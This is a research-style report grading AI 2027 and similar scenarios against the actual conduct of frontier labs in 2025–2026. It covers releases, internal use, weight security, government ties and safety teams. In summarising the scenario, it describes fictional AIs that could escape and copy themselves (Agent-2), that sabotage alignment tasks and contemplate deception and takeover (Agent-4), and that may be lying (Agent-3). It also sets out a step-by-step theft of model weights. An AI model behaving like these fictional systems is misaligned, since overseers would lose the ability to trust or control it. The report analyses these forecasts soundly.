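# How AI labs behaved in 2025–2026 compared with what AGI scenarios predicted

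## The scenarios, the labs and why the labs' conduct is hard to observe

An AGI scenario is a forecast, written as a dated story, of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what would follow. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025 and runs month by month to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in late 2027. Much of the debate about it has concerned dates and capabilities, but it also describes how AI companies announce or hide new models, keep the best ones for their own work, guard them well or badly against theft, deal with the government, and heed or overrule their safety staff. By December 2026, about a year and a half of the period it describes had passed, which is long enough to compare its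 companies with real ones.

The real companies are the frontier labs, those that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

### From training to release

A lab makes a model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output improves. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

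A lab can deploy a working model in stages. Internal deployment comes first, when staff use the model for the company's own tasks, such as writing code or running experiments. The lab may then make a restricted release, giving only vetted organisations access. A public release opens the model to anyone who signs up, usually as a hosted service that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Some developers publish the weights themselves, so theft isn't a concern because anyone can download them. A model can skip the restricted release or never leave internal deployment. The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and the date outsiders can use it.

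In practice the stages overlap. Labs keep retraining a model after they have "finished" it, and Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal systems can change continuously because they have no customers who need stable versions. This makes "first internal use" hard to date precisely. The internal version may also differ from the one on sale. Labs often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal system read private code or launch training runs.

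*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Under that definition, internal deployment ends when the first customer gets access, even though staff keep using the model as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word "exclusively" because it would exclude models used for sensitive work inside a lab while also being on sale. The wider sense suits a study of conduct better, so this report uses "internal deployment" to mean a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not anyone outside can use it.

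Internal use matters so much in the scenarios because a model can help build its successor. The AI Futures Project measures this with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to run, but excludes gains from buying more computing power.

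### How AI 2027 came about

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast that earned a reputation for accuracy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

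In AXRP's episode 50, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024, over a year before publication. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the first. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (group simulations of the arrival of AGI) and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts. The About Us page gives less precise figures: more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario, more than 30 run in all, and hundreds of reviewers.

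The exercises probably bear less on 2025 and 2026 than their number suggests. In the version the page describes, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out what happens after April 2027 in the story, when a US company has just automated its coding. AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, but that forecast rests on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. Nobody has a similar trend line for secrecy, or for how much weight a chief executive gives to the safety team. Dean's supplement on security comes closest. For the rest, the authors presumably relied on expert comment, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and their own judgement.

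The leading lab in AI 2027 is a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. AI 2027 uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one, but this makes the forecast harder to grade. If OpenAI does one thing that OpenBrain does, Anthropic does another and Google a third, a generous reader can combine them into a match even though no single company fits the forecast. A fair comparison therefore has to name the lab responsible for each action.

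The title also causes confusion. The year 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely, but they were never confident in it. Their median dates, by which they gave a milestone a 50% chance of having happened, were later because the forecasts have a long tail. A milestone could arrive only a little before the modal year but decades after it.

The size of the gap varies by forecaster and by milestone. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) asked when a lab would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task the lab's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who did not write the scenario itself, said 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch said 2033. For AGI, the April 2025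 medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began. The team kept the scenario's dates partly because 2027 was still the most likely year and partly because, as both Lifland and Alexander have admitted, changing them would have been a lot of work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that people read the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

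Many of the scenario's predictions about conduct depend on a capability. In it, for example, a lab starts to hide its models, or the government steps in, because the models have become good enough to matter. If the capability comes late, the conduct should too, so its absence on the predicted date is weak evidence against the forecast. But if a lab has the capability and still behaves differently, that counts against the forecast regardless of the date.

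Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On broad points, such as government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in specifics, many of which they considered individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with.

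### RAND's security levels

AI 2027 describes its labs' defences on a scale that RAND published in 2024, after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. RAND described five grades of attack operation by the people, time and money behind them, then defined each security level (SL) as the defences needed to stop the matching grade. The figures below follow the original definitions, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

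| Level | Attacker it should stop | Team | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
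| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers all or most of the time, while for an SL5 system somebody "could plausibly" claim this. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a good deal for a company with thousands of staff, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all. SL4 is less exotic than it sounds, since the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of that grade a year. RAND also says that its lists of measures for each level are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No SL3 certificate exists,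 so a statement that a lab "is at SL3" is somebody's judgement.

RAND drew up the scale for weights. Labs also have algorithmic secrets, the knowledge of how to train better models, and these are much harder to lock up. Weights are a file of terabytes that a company can keep on a few servers behind a narrow connection. A secret may be a few sentences long. It sits in code, in chat messages, on screens and in researchers' heads, and it can leave the building in a conversation at a party. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, sets the two thefts side by side as 1 kilobyte a month against 2 terabytes. (Dean calls this a difference of around a million times. On those figures it is two billion.)

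Stealing weights also gives the thief something different from stealing a training method. The thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore keep separate scales for weights and for what they call algorithmic insights, and note that a company might reasonably be at level 4 on the first and level 2 on the second.

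Dean splits the scale in the same way and adds stricter tests. A lab reaches a given level for weights only if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing them in under two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. So "SL3" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which asset is protected and whose definition they are using.

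### What outsiders can see

Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, uses it for the lab's own research, and releases it in June. Once the model is released, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can examine it, but they know only what the company chooses to tell them about the months before. Kwon and Casper make the general point that external deployment produces observable signals whether or not the developer cooperates, while internal deployment produces none. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, says that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

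Even Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote the scenario's forecast, had to guess how far the labs' internal models were ahead of the public ones. They estimated 1.2 months, with an 80% range from about a week to six months.

Regulators monitor other dangerous industries more closely. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear plants, where US regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before and during testing. They found in January 2026 that the rules for AI require much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and omit the underlying test data, and the law sets up no independent check on them.

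Labs have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. According to Charnock and colleagues, news of a big training run alerts competitors, the share of computing power used for internal work reveals strategy, and a detailed account of safeguards helps anyone trying to get round them. A company may also fear that revealing how little its staff supervise the models would bring scrutiny. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a lab's silence.

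As a result, a disclosure can prove that a lab held back a strong model, but nothing on the public record can prove that a lab has no such model now. A forecast of secrecy is therefore easier to confirm than to refute, and anyone grading it should allow for that. Theft is even harder to rule out, because a clean record may only mean that nobody has noticed a theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about, and most intruders of that class stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them.

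What remains is indirect evidence of eight kinds, each with its own main weakness:

- Forecast texts, meaning the scenarios and their supplements. The authors filled them with specifics they themselves thought unlikely, so one wrong detail proves little, while a vague line can fit almost anything.
- Scorecards, which grade the forecasts against events. The grader decides what counts as a match, and some graders wrote the forecast.
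- Release records. The date on which a release lag ends is public, and the date on which it began usually is not.
- Company reports. These include system cards, the documents that labs publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and safety frameworks, the written policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company chooses most of what goes in.
- Outside investigations by evaluators such as the independent group METR, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. They see what the lab lets them see, for as long as it lets them.
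- Security records, from published standards to reported breaches. An attack enters the record only after somebody detects it and then admits to it.
- Government documents such as contracts, orders and court filings. They give formal terms and, in lawsuits, each side's allegations, but leave out informal pressure and classified work.
- Insiders' accounts, in resignation letters, leaks and interviews. Few people speak, those who do often have a grievance or a job to protect, and each saw only part of the company.

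## The forecasts: what the scenarios said labs would do

The AI Futures Project has edited the AI 2027 web page since publishing it. Most of the visible edits are dated notes about timelines, but at least one changes a line about conduct. In the original April 2025 text, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting" with OpenBrain in late 2026. In the current text, it "begins scaling up" that contracting. A Pentagon contract signed in 2025 would contradict the original wording but not the current one. The April 2025 wording is the actual forecast, so what follows uses it wherever the two differ.

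### Releasing and withholding models

OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it for its own research, while the public still has a weaker model, Agent-0. Early in 2026 several competing products catch up with Agent-0, one of them with downloadable weights, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in the year, with rivals closing in again, it releases Agent-1-mini at a tenth of the price. The company keeps improving its internal copy of Agent-1, so the public is always a little behind, but throughout 2026 it sells something close to its best model.

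That changes in January 2027 with Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running AI experiments. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it, citing the danger. The text puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in scare quotes and adds in brackets that the company actually wants to concentrate on using the model for research.

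A footnote in the AI Futures Project's original scenario adds two mundane reasons for not releasing Agent-2 immediately. The model is still improving quickly with further training, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet. Labs also often take a few months to get from internal results to a release, partly because they test whether they can make the model misbehave. The AI Futures Project therefore expected any lab to delay a release by two or three months. A company matches the January 2027 prediction only if it holds a model back for longer than that, or says openly that it is holding the model back because of the danger.

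Only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 US officials know Agent-2's full abilities. The main text adds "legions" of Chinese spies, but the footnote says "several", which is presumably the forecast. Agent-3 follows in March and also stays in-house. In July 2027 the other US companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3.

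Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini one week before its release. They retrain it on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain sells it despite this danger. According to the scenario, the model is very hard to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring its safeguards), so terrorists can't get much use out of it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

In AI 2027, every release decision from 2026 to mid-2027 depends on whether rivals have caught up. OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 because its lead is long enough. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If competition drives releases as AI 2027 describes, a one-month lead would leave much less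 room to hold a model back.

### Using the best models in-house

The AI Futures Project uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to express how much OpenBrain's internal models speed up its research. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 would give a multiplier of 2, while Agent-2 gives 3. Agent-3 raises it to 4 in March and 10 in June. It then reaches 25 in August and 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. OpenBrain deliberately pursues this speedup because it is racing its US competitors and China's leading lab, the fictional DeepCent, and each part of research it automates brings the next model sooner.

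The March figure is the most useful one for comparing the story with a real lab. By then Agent-3 has automated coding completely. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. This is because experiments still need chips and time to run, and the models are still poor at judging which experiments are worth running. The share of code that AI writes is much easier to report than the multiplier, but a real lab could have AI write nearly all of its code and still have a multiplier well under 4.

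*AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to computing power, which the multiplier leaves out, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by only about 25%. A company could match the early 2026 forecast without anyone outside it noticing.

FutureSearch, whose forecasters gave the latest dates for superhuman coders, doubted that labs would organise themselves like this. In "Commercial Success May Trump the Race to AGI", an objection from April 2025 reprinted in *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), it argued that the scenario requires at least one frontier lab to put most of its resources into AI for its own use. OpenAI, which FutureSearch considered the most likely real-world OpenBrain, had been talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. FutureSearch added about a year to the date its model produced, partly because labs might not make superhuman coders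 their first priority (Schwarz, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*).

This fairly clearly implies that a company dependent on subscriptions has strong reasons to sell its best model and use its chips to serve customers, though FutureSearch didn't spell out the consequences for releases.

Through the end of 2026, though, OpenBrain does that too. The AI Futures Project gives it $35 billion in revenue that year and $40 billion in computing costs, so it can hardly afford not to. The two forecasts don't differ on releases until January 2027. Before then, they differ on how a lab divides its chips and staff between products and its own research, which outsiders mostly can't see. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published that April, FutureSearch thought it more likely than before that frontier labs would increasingly withhold their best models.

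### Guarding weights and secrets

In the AI Futures Project's original scenario, OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees in early 2026 and protects its model weights at security level 2 (SL2), which is enough to stop a lone professional hacker but not an insider. About 150 employees (5%) work on security. They are very capable, according to a footnote, but they mostly can't introduce any policy that might slow research.

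By mid-2026 the company has reached SL3 for its weights. Dean reasons that once a model speeds up research, a six-month lead over China can grow by itself, so protecting it becomes worth some inconvenience, mainly restricting fast internet connections out of the data centres. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, assuming that about 1,000 of their employees handled model weights in their daily work, and thought that Google might already be at SL3.

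In the forecast, algorithmic secrets stay exposed for much longer. Dean expected no significant change in office or staff security through 2026, and thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get something important. Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading US company had access to a good share of each month's most valuable findings in 2024, and forecast that about 2,000 would in 2026. Dean also assumed that 0.5% of them (about 5 people) were leaking to China in 2024, as willing spies or under coercion, and that this would peak at 1% (about 20 people) in 2026.

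These estimates rest on little evidence. The starting rate roughly matches the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, and anonymous polls at security workshops informed some of the other forecasts. In 2027 OpenBrain cuts access to 200 people and later to 100, which it can do because AI has taken over much of the research. The last spy still remains until August.

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Its intelligence services had considered taking Agent-1 in mid-2026 but thought they might get only one chance, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. The AI Futures Project describes the operation step by step:

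1. An insider with an administrator's credentials, who may be a friend, a victim of coercion or a dupe, gives the attackers access to servers that run Agent-2.
2. The attackers extract the encryption keys from those servers.
3. They start a routine update, or wait for one, and copy the model in fragments. About 25 servers each leak about 4% of it, slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic.
4. The fragments travel to China by separate routes. From the first break-in to the last fragment, the job takes less than two hours.

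An AI monitoring the network detects the transfer. OpenBrain tells the White House, but the scenario mentions no public announcement. The theft is consistent with OpenBrain being at SL3, which was never meant to stop a state. A company could therefore do everything the scenario predicts for 2026 and still have its best model stolen a few months later.

Much of this picture was already in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote it after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, compares the labs' defences to those of a random startup. Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, that is, by June 2026 at the latest.

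Aschenbrenner worried first about labs' research secrets and later about their model weights. He argued that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good without the methods used to build it, while the methods then under development could be as much help as having ten times as many chips, or more. He thought companies could protect these methods, because perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation. Labs don't do the same, he argued, because a measure that slows research by 10% hurts the lab that adopts it, even if the country would gain from every lab adopting it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security staff fail to get such measures adopted in early 2026 for the same reason.

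Aschenbrenner and Dean agree that companies will need the government's help to defend against states. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the two forecasts aren't independent. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and AI 2027 links to *Lock Down the Labs*.

### Government

In AI 2027, the Pentagon signs a contract with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The company announces the contract but doesn't draw attention to it. The AI Futures Project chose a type of agreement that avoids the usual procurement rules, but said it was "not at all confident" in that detail.

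In February 2027 OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor). It acts out of self-interest, because only the executive branch could still stop the company; Congress and the courts are too slow. A friendly White House could also cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. The officials are most interested in hacking, where thousands of copies of Agent-2 can search for weaknesses at once.

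A memo to the President lists the options, up to full nationalisation. His advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he adds stricter security terms to the Pentagon contract. From there the government's involvement grows month by month:

- After the theft in February, military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team.
- In May the contract requires a security clearance, within two months, for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models.
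- In August the government wiretaps employees. It also draws up plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- In October a joint committee of company leaders and officials takes over supervision of the company.

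America's allies learn very little of this. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with UK AISI before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release only, so the promise doesn't cover models it uses only internally.

AI 2027 predicts no nationalisation in its main story, which splits into two endings in October 2027. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November. He closes the AGI projects of the five trailing US companies, with their leaders' consent, and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project calls this "soft nationalization". Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten is probably the fairest short version of the forecast: the government pulls the companies into something like a defence contractor's relationship without fully nationalising them.

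Aschenbrenner expected more, but was vague about what. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Buteau, in *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place*, interprets this as not necessarily meaning literal nationalisation. If the phrase is read loosely enough to include OpenBrain's joint committee, the two forecasts barely disagree. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) leaves the claim open because the deadline hasn't passed.

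FutureSearch disagreed with AI 2027 more about the effect of government involvement than about its extent. In AI 2027, officials mostly help the leading lab stay ahead until the scandal of October 2027, while Schwarz listed government intervention among the things that could delay superhuman coders.

### Safety staff

OpenBrain has a competent safety team that loses most of the important arguments. In April 2027 the team tries and fails to determine whether Agent-3 is honest or has just become better at lying. Management says that it takes the concerns seriously and has people looking into them, but that the current methods seem to work, so the burden of proof is on "any naysayers to justify their naysaying". Of the 200 employees who know about Agent-2, 140 work on making models more capable, while only 10 work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and 15 on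 testing for dangerous capabilities and preparing for them.

In May, when the security clearances arrive, some employees lose their access or their jobs. They include non-Americans, people with suspect political views and "AI safety sympathizers", the last group for fear they will talk to the press. The scenario doesn't specify whether officials or managers make that choice, so it would be unfair to score this as a prediction about the company alone.

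The decisive dispute comes in September, over Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that it was sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

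In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The leak leads to a public backlash and subpoenas from Congress. The White House, by then concerned about the company's power as well as its models, sets up the joint committee. The worried researchers can finally make their case to people outside the company.

Both endings start with a 6–4 vote of that committee. In the race ending, it votes to keep using Agent-4, the company applies some quick fixes, and further warnings go unread. In the slowdown ending, it votes to reassess, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and shuts Agent-4 down once they catch it lying. The AI Futures Project based the race ending on what seemed most plausible, so the team's defeat is the closer of the two to a forecast. But the AI Futures Project wasn't confident about it, and wrote in a footnote that the leading company's effort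 to catch a scheming model could easily be significantly greater or smaller than OpenBrain's.

None of this is forecast to happen before April 2027. The closest thing to a prediction about internal influence in 2026 is the footnote about security staff who can't slow research down.

FutureSearch raised a different objection in October 2025, about which company would take OpenBrain's place. It judged Anthropic to be both the lab most focused on speeding up its own research and the one most likely to slow down when risks reached a certain level. FutureSearch argued that, if both are true, the company best placed to act like OpenBrain is also the least inclined to, which makes a story like AI 2027 less likely.

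### Turning the story into testable claims

The table below lists what would confirm or contradict each prediction. A prediction counts as a hit only if all the evidence comes from one named lab. If an event predicted for 2027 has already happened, the prediction counts as right about the conduct but wrong about the date. A 2027 prediction that depends on a capability can also fail before its date.

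| Claim | Date | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release:** the leading lab sells roughly its best model, under pressure from rivals | 2026 | The lab releases its strongest model within a few months of first using it | The lab keeps its strongest model from the public for most of the year |
| **Release:** it withholds a model, citing danger, and uses it for research | January 2027, not yet due | The lab admits to having a stronger model, refuses a public release because of the danger and uses the model widely in-house | The lab has a model close to the top human research engineers and sells it to anyone without unusual delay |
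| **Release:** it sells a cheaper version once rivals catch up | July 2027, not yet due | A weaker relative of the withheld model goes on sale soon after rivals release comparable ones | The lab releases nothing, or releases the full model |
| **Internal use:** the multiplier is 1.5, then about 2 | Early 2026, then the end of 2026 | An estimate covering the whole research process comes out near these figures | Such an estimate stays close to 1 all year |
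| **Internal use:** FutureSearch doubts that many labs will put most of their resources into AI for their own use | No date | Products still take most of the chips and staff at nearly every lab | Several labs put most of both into internal AI |
| **Security:** weights are at SL2, then SL3 | Early 2026, then mid-2026 | An outside assessor finds that the lab could stop criminal groups and insiders by mid-2026, but not before | Criminals or an insider steal weights in the second half of 2026, or an assessor finds weaker defences |
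| **Security:** Situational Awareness has key secrets leaking to China | By June 2026 | A court or government shows that an important unpublished method reached a Chinese lab | Hardly provable |
| **Security:** China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027, not yet due | The lab or the government confirms a theft by the Chinese state | No known theft, which is weak evidence |
| **Government:** the Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading lab | Late 2026 | A first contract for cyber, data analysis or research begins around then | No such contract by the end of the year |
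| **Government:** White House briefings, clearances, plans to seize rivals' data centres | February to August 2027, not yet due | Documents or officials confirm each step | A lab has a model as capable as Agent-2 and officials leave it alone |
| **Government:** no nationalisation | Until October 2027 | The lab's owners and managers stay in charge | The government takes ownership or installs its own management |
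| **Government:** Situational Awareness has a government AGI project | 2027 or 2028, not yet due | A formal programme to build AGI under government direction | No such programme by the end of 2028 |
| **Safety staff:** leaders overrule them, and sympathisers lose their posts | April to September 2027, not yet due | Staff ask the lab to stop using a model internally, and leaders refuse because of competition | Leaders stop using it on their advice with a rival close behind |
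| **Safety staff:** a leak leads to joint oversight | October 2027, not yet due | An insider's disclosure leads to officials sharing control of the lab | A comparable disclosure changes nothing |

A lab that kept its strongest model from the public for most of 2026, citing danger, would contradict the first row and match much of the second earlier than predicted. That would be an error if the forecast is graded on dates, but a success if it is graded on how labs behave once their models become dangerous. A restricted release is even harder to grade, because the scenario has no stage where vetted outside companies get a model first. OpenBrain either sells a model to everyone or keeps it among its own staff and a few dozen officials.

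## Scorecards: how the authors and outsiders graded the forecasts

The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 in February and August 2026, and several outsiders have graded it too. Most of the grading compares the pace of AI progress with the pace in the scenario. Graders discuss company conduct mainly in side remarks, or when they compare a passage from the scenario with a news story.

### How the authors measure pace

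In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo convert each numerical prediction into a pace. At a pace of 1, reality keeps up with the story. At 0.5, it takes twice as long to reach the same point. In its simplest form the calculation is:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time reality took

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, it reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. It actually reached $500 billion in October, after about six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of 33% to 50%, depending on which days one counts from, and Lifland has since quoted 44%. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations were about back on trend. A private company's valuation jumps when it raises money and stays flat in between, so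 the result depends a lot on when it is graded.

Overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got 58–66%. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they didn't want to dominate the result.

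The categories they discuss are benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks that AI can finish, revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up a lab's software research. None of them measures secrecy, security, government involvement or the influence of safety staff. The research speedup comes closest to measuring conduct, since it partly reflects how a lab uses its own models. It also had the worst score, at 17%, mostly because by February the authors thought they had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the story. The speedup had still grown at roughly the rate they expected.

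In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the AI Futures Project had dropped its older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and begun estimating the speedup from internal and public models separately.

The authors also use the pace to project when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their calculation assumes the story reaches this milestone at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At a pace of 75%, it would take 2.33 years and arrive in the summer of 2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

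*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, judged progress to be about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay in the first six months is a pace of about 83%, which is well above 65% but within the range that the authors' averaging choices produce. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd scored forecasts of capability, so a good score doesn't show that a forecaster understands how labs behave.

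### Conduct in the authors' gradings

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the 2025 part of the story passage by passage and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Their clearest verdict on the companies was that the story had overstated the leader's advantage. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals 3–9 months behind, but they now saw a lead of 0–2 months among the top US companies. The shorter lead weakens the release predictions for 2027.

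The AI Futures Project's grading doesn't name a leading company. A commenter there asked which one was supposed to be leading and argued that none was, because different labs were ahead in different areas.

Other passages about conduct were not really graded. In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and Agent-1 is a model "under internal development". The grading comment, that AI was helping a lot with coding and less with other research, is about what the models could do. OpenBrain also reassures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. The grading of that passage covers hacking and biological weapons but not what any lab told officials. The passage on OpenBrain's written rules for model behaviour was marked correct, but the authors admit that this was easy because it was already true when they published.

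In August the AI Futures Project called its early 2026 section "very on-point" and its mid-2026 section "more of a miss", mainly because China apparently hadn't consolidated its AI projects. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve the SL3 rating that OpenBrain has by then, because neither company was secure against AI agents.

This was a strict reading, since the sentence in the story is about the server that holds OpenBrain's weights, and Dean grades weights and secrets separately. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the labs might look better on weights alone and that AI agents don't fit neatly into RAND's classes of attacker. The authors deserve some credit for marking themselves down, but they graded a broader claim than the one they had made. Whether either lab's weights were at SL3 in mid-2026 is still unresolved.

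### Two independent scorecards

An online tracker follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. Its maker, who has no connection to the scenario's authors, uses AI agents to collect evidence and manually approves each status change. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

The scorecard's maker concluded that the risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Benchmark scores and computing power were mostly behind the forecasts, but several predictions about safety, security and government came true on time or early. The main examples were the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use.

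The totals only weakly support this pattern, since just seven of the 53 predictions are marked as ahead or behind. Some of the confirmed predictions may also have come true early or late, but the totals don't show this. When a reader questioned the claim about late capabilities, the scorecard's maker narrowed it to a few cases. One was the research speedup, where the 1.5 multiplier still had no clean public demonstration.

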